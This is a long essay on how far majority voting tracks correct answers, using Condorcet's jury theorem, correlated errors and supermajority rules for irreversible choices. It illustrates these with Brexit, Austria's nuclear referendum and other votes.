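Adding two voters to a group makes a correct majority more likely if each voter is right with probability *p* above one half. The new voters can change the result only if a single vote decided it, and that vote was right with probability *p*. They therefore turn a wrong result into a right one with probability (1 − p)p², and a right result into a wrong one with probability p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger whenever *p* is above one half. In a very large group, the share of correct votes will be close to *p*, by the law of large numbers, so a correct majority is nearly certain.

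The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a huge electorate will get the answer right if its members are competent on average, even if some are less competent than others. Suppose one voter in ten understands nuclear engineering and the other nine toss coins. About 55% of the votes will be correct (10% from the informed voters and 45% from the rest), which is enough for a correct majority when there are thousands of voters. The theorem's main attraction for technical questions is that uninformed votes cancel out, so the informed voters decide the result.

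### Competent or not?

The right-hand column of the table shows that if voters are slightly less likely than a coin flip to be right, a larger electorate is more likely to get the answer wrong. Nobody can tell from the vote count which column an electorate belongs in. A 52–48 result is what you would expect if each voter had a 0.52 chance of being right, but also if each had a 0.48 chance, in which case the losing side was right. Someone who finds those two values equally plausible learns nothing from the result about which side was right.

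A track record can help show whether people are competent to judge familiar questions. We know that weather forecasters are competent because we can compare thousands of their forecasts with the weather. But competence depends on the class of questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people may be right more often than not about questions in general but wrong more often than not about confusing ones. A decision without precedent belongs both to the broad class of political questions, where voters may do reasonably well, and to the class of questions that nobody has yet seen answered, where voters have no track record. It is therefore hard to justify setting *p*, the probability that a voter is right, at 0.55 rather than 0.45.

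The way officials word the options can also push a voter's competence below one half. A voter in 2016 who picked at random among staying in the EU and the Norwegian, Turkish and Canadian arrangements would have voted Leave three times in four, so if staying was best, her *p* was 0.25. The philosopher David Estlund calls this kind of difficulty the "disjunction problem". Christian List and Robert Goodin have shown that the theorem can work with more than two options, provided each voter is more likely to pick the best one than any other. With three options, a 40% chance of picking the best is enough if the other two have a 30% chance each. But the best option has to be on the ballot, and when a country is doing something new, perhaps no one has thought of that option.

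A further result shows how strange the theorem becomes in a national vote. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right once the votes are in. If *d* is the winning margin in votes, it is

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ)

assuming that the two options were equally likely to be right beforehand. With 14 voters and a *p* of 0.7, an 8–6 majority is right 84.5% of the time. Only the margin matters, not the number of voters. Austria's No side won by 30,068 votes, so even at a *p* of 0.5001 the formula makes it more than 99.999% certain that Austrians were right to leave their plant unopened. If 30,068 No voters, fewer than one in 50, had voted Yes instead, the formula would have made it just as certain that Austrians were right to open it. Nobody should be that confident in either conclusion. The main mistake is to treat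 more than three million votes as independent.

### Errors that move together

A secret ballot keeps people from copying one another's votes, but it doesn't make the votes independent. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists never speak to each other, but they study the same bank balance sheets and use the same theories. If the balance sheets make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the panel will be wrong together.

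Suppose all voters rely on a single source, which is sound with probability 0.7 and misleading with probability 0.3. Each voter is right 60% of the time when the source is sound and 40% of the time when it is misleading. A single voter is therefore right 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). A majority of 101 voters is right about 69% of the time, and adding more voters cannot raise that above 70%, because a large crowd is almost certain to be wrong when the source is misleading.

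The larger group is still better than the single voter, and Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that this holds quite generally. They call a problem easy if voters are more often right than wrong about it, and difficult if they are more often wrong. Bigger groups do better if voters are more likely to face an easy problem than an equally difficult one, but their reliability only approaches the share of problems that are easy. If 80% are easy, the limit is 80%. When easy problems are not more likely in this sense, bigger groups can do worse. In another of their examples, voters are right 99% of the time on half of all problems and 49% of the time on the other half. A single voter is right 74% of the time, and a very large group only 50%.

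Correlated errors therefore weaken the case for large electorates but don't destroy it. They are probably worst when a question has no precedent, because voters have little independent evidence. In 2003 one Estonian could ask a cousin in Finland about life in the EU while her neighbor asked someone in Spain. British voters in 2016 had no one to ask about leaving, so millions relied on the same few forecasts and slogans. A crowd could become almost infallible only if each member brought new evidence, like doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient. Another voter who has read the same newspaper adds only another interpretation of the same evidence.

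Goodin and Spiekermann's *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018) defends majority voting using looser versions of the independence and competence assumptions, and ends by discussing the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election. Goodin and Spiekermann worry about how untruthful the campaigns were, including campaigners who didn't care whether their claims were true, but they decline to judge whether voters chose well. In a 2019 Oxford University Press blog post, *Truth and truthfulness in democracy (and the problem of Brexit)*, Spiekermann adds that false claims about a "Brexit dividend" may have swung the result if they misled 5% of voters.

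A small group of misinformed voters can swing a close referendum if they all err in the same direction. If 5% of voters believe a false claim and all vote for the worse option, more than 52.6% of the other voters (0.5 ÷ 0.95) must choose the better option for it to win. Random errors do much less damage because they cancel out. Brown's *Propaganda, Misinformation, and the Epistemic Value of Democracy* reviews evidence that deliberation can't entirely correct misinformation, so more discussion may not be enough to fix the problem.

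But honest campaigns wouldn't have been enough either. They could have corrected the claim about £350 million a week, but they couldn't have told voters about effects that nobody foresaw. When no source contains the information, all voters lack it, and their mistakes tend to be in the same direction even if nobody has lied to them.

### Does a right answer exist yet?

The jury theorem also needs a correct option that doesn't depend on how people vote. Many technical questions have one. A reactor either will or won't have a serious accident in the next thirty years, and its safety doesn't depend on the referendum result. Even then, the available evidence may be inconclusive, and adding more voters doesn't add evidence.

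A transformative choice creates a deeper difficulty. Suppose the correct option is the one people will be glad to have. In the earlier example of 100 voters, 70 would come to approve of whichever option they got, so either one would turn out to be "correct". Neither is correct at the time of the vote, so the voters' competence *p*, the probability of finding the correct option, is undefined rather than low.

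One response is to judge the options by what people value now. Voters can then be right or wrong about which option better serves those values. But the answer matters less to people once their values have changed. Someone may vote for a new energy policy because she correctly judges that it will protect her mining town, but her children may not care whether it does.

A more promising approach is to use standards that people are likely to keep whatever happens. Spiekermann mentions unemployment and the risk of nuclear war. Almost everyone will still want to avoid lung disease and reactor accidents ten years after a vote on nuclear power, whichever side wins. The theorem can apply to those parts of a choice, but not to how much prosperity a country should give up for more control over its own laws, if living with either outcome changes how people weigh the two.

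In *Before and After Epistemic Democracy* (2025), Horn rejects the idea that public policies are correct by some external standard, and would treat elections only as a way of adding up what people want. This view fits the questions of value in a transformative choice better than the jury theorem does. It seems wrong about reactor safety, because a majority can want a plant to be safe and be mistaken about whether it is. It also gives up the claim that a vote is evidence of anything beyond people's wishes.

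### Voters who answer different questions

Even when a correct answer exists, voters may not all be looking for it. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) describes philosopher Jonathan Wolff's example in which some people vote for their own interests and others for what they think is the common good. Option A is better for 40% of voters and option B for the other 60%. In both groups, 80% believe that B serves the common good.

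| Voters | How they decide | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 who are better off under A | Own interest | 40 | 0 |
| 60 who are better off under B | Common good | 12 | 48 |
| Total | | 52 | 48 |

A wins, although it is worse for most people and only 20% think it serves the common good.

Berndt Rasmussen (2013), in *Democracy and the Common Good*, replies that mistakes cause this result, not mixed motives. If the common good is whatever benefits the majority and no voter is mistaken, B wins regardless of the mix of motives. She also gets the same 52–48 result when everyone votes only on self-interest but 12 of the 60 misjudge what is good for them.

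She is right that mixed motives do no harm without mistakes, but they can make mistakes more harmful. In Wolff's example, the mistakes changed the result only because the voters' motives were mixed. If all of them had voted for the common good, B would have won 80–20 even though a fifth of them were wrong. If all had voted on self-interest and a fifth of each group had misjudged it, B would still have won 56–44.

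This matters more when a question is new, because mistakes are likely to be more common. Voters facing a transformative choice may also have more kinds of motive. Some will vote for their present interests and others for the interests they expect to have afterwards. In Austria in 1978, some voted on whether Chancellor Kreisky should keep his job. The number of No votes therefore does not measure how many Austrians thought the plant unsafe, even though governments often describe a referendum as the people's verdict on a technology.

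### Would the knowledgeable do better?

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that if voters can't judge a question, people who know more should decide it. He compares an incompetent electorate to a jury that convicts someone after ignoring the evidence. The defendant has a right not to lose his freedom that way, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right not to live under an incompetent electorate's decisions. He suggests that a country might limit the vote to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge, or give them extra votes. Political theorists call such a system "epistocracy".

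The jury theorem offers little defense against this proposal. *Condorcet's Jury Theorem and the Optimum Number of Voters*, an earlier article by Brennan, argues that if the theorem's conditions hold, there is no significant benefit to having more than 100,000 people vote. At a *p* of 0.51, a majority of 100,000 independent voters would be wrong only about once in eight billion decisions. Someone who values referendums only for their accuracy could therefore accept excluding most of the electorate.

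Brennan's argument from competence applies to whoever decides, whether voters or experts. It seems especially strong for choices that remake a society, since so much is at stake for people who disagree. If the experts can't foresee the result of such a choice either, the people they govern could make the same complaint that the defendant makes about the jury.

Estlund grants that some people know more than others but still rejects epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. In his view, nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who is competent, so those who lose their vote can reasonably object to living under other people's decisions. People who pass a knowledge test will tend to be richer and better educated, and may share biases that the test can't detect. Critics can answer that democracies already deny children the vote without examining them one by one. On a familiar question, they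 might also point to a group's record of good decisions, but no group has such a record on an unprecedented question, so Estlund's objection is strongest here.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore makes a different reply in *Democratic Reason*, arguing that large, inclusive groups tend to decide better because their members think in different ways. American Political Science Association's *Political Epistemology* (2021) describes this as going "against the grain of empirical work on public opinion", which has found that many voters know little about politics. One basis for Landemore's view is an identity about estimates:

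squared error of the average guess = average squared error − variance of the guesses

Suppose the true value of something is 60. Three experts with the same training guess 70, 72 and 74, so their average is off by 12. Three laypeople guess 20, 55 and 99. Two of these guesses are much further off than any expert's, but the average of all three is 58, which is off by only 2.

These numbers are favorable to the laypeople. If all three had guessed far too low, their average would have been worse than the experts'. The identity guarantees that a group's average is at least as accurate as its members are on average, but not that it is more accurate than the best of them. Still, variety seems especially valuable when nobody knows in advance which kind of knowledge will matter. An engineer may know most about a reactor's cooling system, while someone who lives nearby may know more about whether people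 could evacuate on the only road out. Voters can't express this knowledge on a yes-or-no ballot, so it helps only if people talk to one another before they vote.

Evidence on expert forecasting gives limited support to both sides. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. The experts did only slightly better than chance and no better than well-informed people from other fields, though they easily beat a group of undergraduates. Some knowledge therefore helped a good deal, as Brennan would expect, but specialist knowledge added little. *Voter Motivation and the Quality of Democratic Choice* (Mechtenberg and Tyran, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which voters were more willing to collect information than standard theory predicts. This suggests that ignorance isn't always due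 to laziness, but willing voters still can't collect information that doesn't exist.

Experts have also misjudged new technologies. A 1975 study for American regulators estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. A core at Three Mile Island melted four years later. By the end of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's reactors had run for a combined 14,000 years or so, and three accidents had melted five cores. The comparison is rough, because the study covered only American designs, but the worldwide risk was probably several times higher than its estimate. Voters who trusted the estimate would have been too optimistic, but closer to the truth than voters who expected a meltdown every few months.

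Economists had long studied the effects of trade barriers, and their average long-run forecast for Brexit was roughly right, while most Leave voters expected the economy to improve. Predictions about the immediate reaction to the vote were worse, and the recession the Treasury had warned of never came. Economists also had no special insight into how strongly people would come to identify as Leavers or Remainers. This record supports relying on experts to estimate costs and accident rates, but it gives little reason to let them decide alone whether a country should accept those costs and risks, or what kind of society it should become.

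## Should an irreversible choice need more than a simple majority?

Britain chose to leave the EU with 51.9% of the vote, and Austria turned down nuclear power with 50.5%. Referendums on such questions need a rule for how large a majority is enough. Most referendums need only a simple majority, meaning more than half of the valid votes. A supermajority rule sets a higher bar, such as 60% or two thirds, and keeps things as they are if the vote falls short.

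### The case for half plus one

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions:

- it always gives a result, which may be a tie
- it doesn't matter which voter casts which vote
- if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too
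- if an option is tied or ahead and one voter moves toward it, it wins

The proof uses the second condition to establish that only the number of votes on each side counts. If the numbers are equal, switching every vote leaves them equal but has to reverse the result, so the result must be a tie. The last condition then means that one extra vote breaks the tie.

A 60% rule breaks only the third condition, which May called neutrality. If 55 people vote for a change and 45 vote against it, the status quo stands, and it would still stand if everyone switched sides. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* argues that a departure from neutrality needs a justification but isn't wrong in itself, just as someone prone to overeating may sensibly make it harder to accept food than to refuse it. That seems right for irreversible choices. May's theorem treats the options as if they differed only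 in name, but a country can usually vote again after rejecting an irreversible change, and it can't undo the change once it's made.

The political scientist Douglas Rae took a different approach and asked which rule would let a person get her way most often if she didn't know what proposals would come up. His answer was also simple majority, and Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved it. In the basic case, each voter is equally likely to favor or oppose a proposal, whatever the others think. With five voters, your chances of getting your way are:

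| Votes needed to pass | If you are in favor | If you are against | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 4 of 5 | 31% | 94% | 63% |
| 5 of 5 | 6% | 100% | 53% |

The average is the right thing to look at only if both kinds of defeat are equally bad. Suppose that passing a proposal harms each opponent by *a*, and rejecting it harms each supporter by *b*. Passing it then does less harm overall only if the share of supporters is greater than

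a ÷ (a + b)

If an opponent would lose as much from the change as a supporter would lose from its refusal, the threshold is one half. If the opponent would lose 1.5 times as much, it is 60%, and if she would lose twice as much, it is two thirds. Choosing a threshold therefore means judging how much worse it is to make a change wrongly than to refuse one wrongly.

This formula assumes that everyone votes. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* studies large elections in which voting is voluntary and takes some effort, and finds that a two-thirds rule gives opponents four times the weight of supporters, instead of twice. People who care more are more likely to vote, so a simple majority already partly reflects how strongly each side feels. A supermajority requirement may therefore favor opponents more than its designers intended.

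### The harm of being outvoted

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau proposed that the graver a question is, the closer the vote should come to unanimity, and that a smaller majority should be enough when the question is more urgent. The two maxims conflict when a decision is both grave and urgent, and Rousseau didn't say which should take priority.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned the first maxim into a calculation in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Raising the required majority reduces the harm that others can do by outvoting you, and unanimity removes it. But a higher requirement also increases the effort of reaching agreement, especially near unanimity, where any single person can hold out for a better deal. The best majority is the one that minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the effort, and the calculation gives no special status to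 50%. For example, if moving from 50% to 60% cuts the expected harm from 40 to 25 and raises the effort from 5 to 10, the move is worth making because the total falls from 45 to 35.

Buchanan and Tullock's cost argument may not favor any single majority, simple or larger. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) points out that they assumed the total-cost curve is bowl-shaped. If it isn't, several majorities may be equally good, or the best answer may be unanimity or leaving the matter to private choice. The curve is even harder to draw for a transformative choice, because people don't know in advance how much the change will harm them.

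Voters may know roughly who will bear the harm. *On the Optimal Majority Rule* models a group that votes on proposals one after another. Requiring unanimity delays decisions too long, while a low threshold lets poor proposals pass. The best threshold equals the probability that a member does better than average from a proposal. Suppose closing the coal mines makes 80 people better off by 1 each and 20 people worse off by 4 each. The average gain is zero and 80% of people do better than that, so the threshold should be 80%, which is also what *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*) gives. This is a good reason to require a large majority when a change would transform a few communities and leave most people much as they were.

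### Where 64% comes from

Supermajority rules can also keep a country from replacing its constitution over and over. Suppose a third of voters rank three constitutions in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so under simple majority the country could keep switching indefinitely. A threshold above two thirds prevents this cycle, but no fixed threshold short of unanimity prevents cycles for every number of options. MacIver (2017) notes that with *N* options the same pattern can produce majorities of 1 − 1/*N*, or 90% with ten options.

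Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, showed that under certain conditions, if a challenger needs 64% of the vote to win, no challenger can beat the policy at the voters' average position. In their model, each voter is a point on a map, with one direction for each issue, and prefers whichever policy is closer. A challenger to the average policy splits the voters along a straight line and gets only those on its own side. With two issues, if voters are spread evenly over a region with no dents in it, a line through the average position leaves at most five ninths of them (55.6%) on one side. This limit rises with more issues but never exceeds 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, so no challenger can reach 64%.

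The result also holds if views become smoothly less common away from a center, but not if voters form separate camps. Three equal camps can produce the two-thirds cycle. The rule is least reliable in a badly divided country, which may be where people want it most. It also protects against instability but not error, since a 64% majority may be as ignorant of what it is choosing as a 51% majority.

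### Keeping the option to decide later

More recent models deal directly with irreversible choices. In *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, Messner and Polborn (2012) model a country that can either adopt a project permanently now or postpone the decision for one period. Each period, the project gives a net benefit of 1 − *c* to everyone it suits and a net loss of *c* to everyone else. Voters know whether it suits them now but not whether it will suit them later. If they wait, they find out before voting again.

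Messner and Polborn treat all values of *c* between 0 and 1 as equally likely and give each voter an even chance of gaining. If the country must decide once and for all, simple majority is the best rule. If it can wait, the best threshold lies between about 63.6% and 66.7%, and simple majority is worse than any other rule, including unanimity.

A project with a *c* of 0.6 is worthwhile only if it suits more than 60% of voters, but under simple majority rule 51% can pass it. Fear of later votes makes this problem worse, because someone the project suits today may vote for it even though she expects to lose by it overall. She thinks a majority will impose it later anyway, perhaps when it no longer suits her. A higher threshold reduces that fear, which makes it safer for her to vote no.

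Messner and Polborn found that a supermajority is still best when the project is partly reversible. If the chance that the country could undo it without loss is at most 50%, the best threshold is between 63.6% and 75%. Undoing the project takes the same supermajority as adopting it, so a voter can't count on it being reversed.

The case for a high threshold relies heavily on the assumption that voters learn by waiting. That assumption suits a country considering the euro, which can watch its neighbors use it, better than a country that would be the first to make a transformative choice. With no neighbors to watch, the first country gains less from waiting, and so less from a high threshold that protects its ability to wait. Messner and Polborn also found that the best threshold moves back toward a simple majority if people's preferences are stable.

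Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, extend the idea to a country that can keep voting indefinitely until it leaves. Staying is worth ½ to everyone in each period, while leaving is worth 1 to the winners and 0 to the losers. The share of winners goes up and down with events such as a recession or a refugee crisis. If leaving were reversible, the country should leave whenever more than half would gain. But if it can't return, staying has an extra value, because it can still leave next time. If the share of winners is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, their condition for the best threshold becomes

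p = (1 − √(1 − δ)) ÷ δ

where δ is the weight people give to the next period compared with this one. The threshold is 59% if δ is 0.5, 69% if it is 0.8 and 76% if it is 0.9. People who care more about the future should demand a larger majority before closing off a choice.

Nobody knows the right δ for a real referendum, but Moldovanu and Rosar also found that setting the required majority too low can do far more damage than setting it too high. A country that wrongly stays can correct the mistake at a later vote. This reasoning depends on leaving being irreversible, so it fits secession better than Brexit, since Britain can apply to rejoin the EU, though perhaps on worse terms.

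### Does a high bar treat voters as equals?

Under a 60% rule, it takes three Yes votes to offset two No votes. In *Counting the Many*, Schwartzberg objects that this fails to treat citizens' judgments with equal respect. One of her examples is the 2005 referendum on electoral reform in British Columbia. A citizens' assembly had spent months on the proposal, and 57.7% of voters supported it, with majorities in 77 of 79 districts. The proposal failed because the government had required 60%.

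Schwartzberg also argues that supermajority rules protect powerful minorities rather than vulnerable ones. A veto for 41% of voters doesn't help a vulnerable group that makes up 5%, but it may be very useful to a powerful minority that prefers the status quo. American senators long used the filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote, against civil rights laws. She accepts that a bias toward the status quo can be justified in a few cases, such as jury verdicts and some basic rights.

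In *Counting the Many Interview with Melissa Schwartzberg* (Bullock and Long, 2024), Schwartzberg suggests other ways to slow down big decisions, such as compulsory delays or a second majority vote. She also suggests that an Indigenous group could have a veto over decisions about its water rights. Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, argues that delays and repeated votes also favor the status quo.

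They do, but not to the same degree. A steady 55% majority can win two votes in a row, but it can never win under a 60% rule. If the worry is that voters are reacting to a recent accident or a passing crisis, a delay addresses it more fairly than a higher threshold does. A targeted veto also suits the mining town better because it lets the people whose lives would change most block the change, though it is hard to decide who belongs to that group. Still, Schwartzberg's objection doesn't defeat the argument from irreversibility, which gives extra weight to the option that leaves later voters a choice, whoever supports it.

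### Thresholds in practice

In March 1979, 51.6% of those who voted in Scotland supported a Scottish assembly. But the British Parliament had amended the law creating the assembly so that the government had to propose repealing it unless 40% of registered voters said yes. Turnout was about 64%, so only 33% did. Scotland got no assembly and did not vote again until 1997, when 74% said yes. The new parliament opened twenty years after the first vote, a long delay from a rule that protected against a change Parliament could have reversed anyway.

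The Scottish bar differed from an ordinary supermajority because it counted people who didn't vote. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, observes that theorists usually compare simple majorities with higher or lower thresholds and pay less attention to whether nonvoters count. A quorum makes the result depend on turnout or on the share of all registered voters in favor. Scotland used the second kind, called an approval quorum, under which staying at home has the same effect as voting no whenever the quorum decides the result.

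A turnout quorum can make staying at home more effective than voting no. The Council of Europe's code on referendums gives the example of an electorate in which 48% favor a proposal, 5% oppose it and 47% don't intend to vote. If the result is valid only when at least half the electorate votes, the opponents can defeat the proposal by staying at home, whereas voting would raise turnout to 53% and let it pass. Such a boycott also weakens ballot secrecy, since anyone seen at a polling station probably supports the proposal.

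The Venice Commission therefore advises against both kinds of quorum, except on matters of fundamental constitutional importance, where it accepts an approval quorum or a special majority. It also wants countries to set their referendum rules in general law rather than for a particular vote. Serbia followed the main advice and abolished its quorum. In January 2022 its voters approved changes to the constitution by 60.24% on a turnout of 30.65%, according to the Venice Commission's *Joint opinion on the constitutional and legal framework*. Fewer than one in five registered voters voted Yes, which seems thin support for changing a constitution. An approval quorum of a quarter of the electorate, like the one Taiwan's 2025 nuclear vote missed, would have blocked the changes without making a boycott more effective than a No vote.

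Montenegro used a plain supermajority in its May 2006 vote on leaving its union with Serbia. The EU had proposed a threshold of 55% as a compromise between the government and the parties that wanted to stay. Independence got 55.5%, about 2,000 votes more than it needed, and Serbia recognized the new state within weeks. The threshold probably helped, because the government could show that it had met a stricter standard than a simple majority. But if only 54% had voted for independence, Montenegro would have stayed in the union even though a clear majority had voted to leave.

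Federal countries often use a double majority, which requires a majority of voters and also a majority of regions. Swiss constitutional changes need a majority of both voters and cantons. In 2020, 50.7% of voters backed a proposal to make companies liable for abuses abroad, but it failed because most cantons rejected it. Uri, with fewer than 40,000 people, counts for as much in the canton vote as Zurich, with about 1.6 million. Australia requires a national majority and majorities in at least four of its six states, and has approved only 8 of 45 proposals. Even a 1977 proposal to hold elections for both houses of parliament on the same day failed, with 62.2% of the national vote, because it carried only three states.

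A double majority sets a high bar even for minor changes. The better argument for it is that when a change would affect regions very differently, support from most of them shows that one region isn't imposing it on the rest.

Canada chose not to set a numerical threshold for a province to secede. In 1995, 49.4% of Quebec's voters supported a proposal for sovereignty. The Supreme Court later held that a clear majority on a clear question would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate, and the Clarity Act of 2000 lets the House of Commons decide after the vote whether the majority was clear. Quebec's legislature responded with a law stating that half the votes plus one is enough. The Clarity Act lets the House consider turnout and the fairness of the campaign, but it also lets one side of the dispute set the threshold after seeing the result.

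Choosing the threshold beforehand avoids that problem, but a country then needs a rule for choosing the threshold. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative could defeat it under the rule's own requirement. For example, a 60% rule is self-stable if no rival rule has the support of 60% of voters. They found that in some situations no voting rule is self-stable.

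### The Brexit vote under five rules

The British Parliament set no special threshold for the 2016 referendum. Under most of the rules above, the same votes would have kept Britain in the EU.

| Rule | What Leave needed | What Leave got | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Over 50% of valid votes | 51.9% | Leave |
| 55% | 18.45 million votes | 17.41 million | Stay |
| 60% | 20.13 million votes | 17.41 million | Stay |
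| 40% of the electorate | 18.6 million votes | 17.41 million (37.4%) | Stay |
| Majority in all four nations | Over 50% in each | England 53.4%, Wales 52.5%, Northern Ireland 44.2%, Scotland 38.0% | Stay |

The table can't show what would have happened under another rule, because the campaigns and turnout would have been different. Some people who voted Leave as a protest might have felt freer to do so with a 60% bar. Others might not have bothered to vote.

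A higher threshold would have made any Leave majority last longer. With 55% of the same total vote, Leave would have led by about 3.4 million votes. By Kellner's calculations, deaths and new voters alone shifted the balance by that much within nine years. With 60%, Leave would have led by 6.7 million, enough to offset the turnover of voters but not the changes of mind as well. When a decision takes years to carry out, it is reasonable to want a majority that will last that long.

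The four-nations rule would have given Northern Ireland, with about 3% of the population, a veto over the rest. That is hard to defend as a general principle, but the border with the Republic of Ireland made Brexit a much bigger change for Northern Ireland than for most of England.

Remain would also have failed most of these tests. It won the votes of only 34.7% of the electorate and majorities in two nations. The higher thresholds in the table produce "Stay" only because they apply to leaving.

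### What happens if the vote fails

A supermajority requirement protects the default, meaning whatever happens if the proposal doesn't reach the required majority. The models of irreversible choice assume that the default stays the same, so a project rejected in one period can be chosen on the same terms in the next. This is roughly true of a country considering whether to replace its constitution, but many defaults change over time.

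Suppose a country votes on whether to teach a dying minority language in its schools. The measure needs 60% to pass and gets 58%. Nobody voted to let the language die, but children grow up without it, and a later majority can't bring back the last native speakers. The supermajority rule has blocked a reversible policy that could have prevented an irreversible loss.

The formula *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*) shows how much this matters. Suppose each year under the wrong option does the same harm to each person who voted against it, and an irreversible mistake lasts 50 years while a reversible one lasts 10.

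| What is irreversible | Wrong change lasts | Wrong refusal lasts | Best threshold for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the change | 50 years | 10 years | 83% |
| Both | 50 years | 50 years | 50% |
| Only the default | 10 years | 50 years | 17% |

The last row means that the default no longer deserves protection, and that if any choice should have to meet a high threshold, it is the decision to do nothing. Still, no country should let 17% of voters impose a policy on everyone else, and two contradictory proposals could both pass with a threshold that low.

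Moldovanu and Rosar's work points to the same conclusion. In a second version of their model, staying also becomes permanent if it wins by a large enough margin, and a narrow result either way leads to another vote. Setting the bar too low is then no longer much more dangerous than setting it too high. Moldovanu and Rosar took the idea from Nigel Farage, who said before the 2016 referendum that a 52–48 win for Remain would be "unfinished business". With a 60% bar for both sides, the actual result would have led to another vote. This rule treats the two options more equally, but it would also have prolonged the uncertainty that discouraged British firms from investing.

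People may also disagree about whether the status quo will stay the same. A Remainer in 2016 could argue that Britain could still leave the EU in any later year, so only leaving would close off a choice. A Leaver could answer that the EU kept taking on new powers and that each year inside made leaving harder. The treaties did let members leave, but the Leaver's fear was reasonable, and anyone who shared it would have seen a 60% threshold for leaving as a way to make membership permanent.

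Once a change has happened, it becomes the default, and reversing it requires the same supermajority. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 62.5% of Britons with a view wanted to rejoin the EU, barely enough to pass a 60% threshold after years of regret about leaving. If people also get used to whatever they have, a supermajority rule may protect whichever option came first.

A country can reduce the problem by pausing the change while it decides, as the Swiss did with their ten-year halt to new nuclear plants. But someone still has to choose what the pause covers and which side needs more than a simple majority. If 55% of voters wanted to stop a technology that companies were already spreading, whether it kept spreading would depend on which side needed 60%.

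## Does it help to try first and vote again?

Raising the threshold makes a change harder to pass but doesn't help voters understand it. They could learn more by living with the change for a while before voting on whether to keep it. Stockholm did this in 2006 with its congestion charge, a fee for driving into or out of the inner city. Only 43% of the city's voters supported the charge just before a seven-month trial, but 53% voted for it in a referendum seven weeks after the trial ended. Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* contrasts this with Edinburgh, where a clear majority rejected a similar charge before anyone had tried it.

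### Winners who don't know it yet

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed how voters can reject a change that most of them would like, even if everyone knows how many people will gain. Suppose that 51 of 100 voters would gain 5 each from a reform and the other 49 would lose 1 each. Only 49 of the winners know who they are. The remaining 51 voters consist of 2 winners and 49 losers, and none of them can tell which she is. Each therefore expects

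(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) ÷ 51 ≈ −0.76

and votes no. The reform fails by 51 votes to 49, although it would have made a majority better off and produced a total gain of 206.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a change that most of them will dislike. If each of 100 voters has a 20% chance of gaining 10 and an 80% chance of losing 1, each expects to gain 1.2 on average, so they all vote yes. About 80 of them then end up worse off, and they can repeal the change at the next vote only if it can be undone.

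A country finds out who loses from an unpopular reform only by passing it, so a country that rejects the reform has no new reason to accept it later. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that voting favors the status quo over time. They point to South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened the economy to trade against the wishes of business owners, who later became the policy's strongest defenders.

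Those governments are an awkward precedent for authorization because they didn't ask for permission. The later support also may not show that the early opponents were wrong. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a reply by Antonio Ciccone under the same title, argues that a reform draws people into the activities it rewards. They then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known exactly how it would affect them. For example, a manufacturer who has rebuilt her factory to make exports will defend free trade even if she was better off before.

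### Why a majority may refuse a free trial

A voter can't simply keep the changes that suit her and drop the rest, as she could if she were experimenting on her own, because other people will help decide what happens after the trial. In *Learning While Voting*, Strulovici (2010) identifies two risks for her. She may lose from a change that a majority gains from and keeps (the "loser trap"), or gain from one that a majority abandons ("winner frustration").

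A group of three is enough to show the loser trap. Each person is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 4 from a change, and would learn which from a free trial. After the trial, they would vote on whether to keep the change.

| Result of the trial | Probability | Majority decision | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three gain | 1/8 | Keep | 3 |
| Two gain, one loses | 3/8 | Keep | −2 |
| One gains or none does | 4/8 | Drop | 0 |

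The expected total is 3/8 − 6/8 = −3/8, so all three vote against the trial, although any of them would choose it if she could decide for herself alone. If keeping the change required unanimity, the expected total would be +3/8 and they would all vote to try it. But if winners gained 4 and losers lost only 1, a unanimity rule would let a single loser deny the other two a large benefit.

No fixed threshold works best in every case. In Strulovici's main model, a threshold that rises on a schedule agreed in advance can solve the problem. A fairly small share of voters could keep the trial going at first, but continuing it would take more votes each year, because a good reform should produce more winners over time. Committing to run the trial for five years regardless of the results might not help, since nobody could act on what they learned until it ended.

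In a very large electorate, voters in this model behave as if a trial had no value, because each person has almost no control over what the country does with what it learns. A national referendum may therefore be a poor way to get approval for an experiment that would benefit the country. The practical advice is less certain, because in *Collective experimentation*, a laboratory study, groups using simple majority rule did better than groups using the rule recommended on theoretical grounds.

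Trials can also go on too long. If the evidence against a change comes from accidents that hurt a few people at a time, those who haven't been hurt yet may keep voting to continue and give too little weight to those who have.

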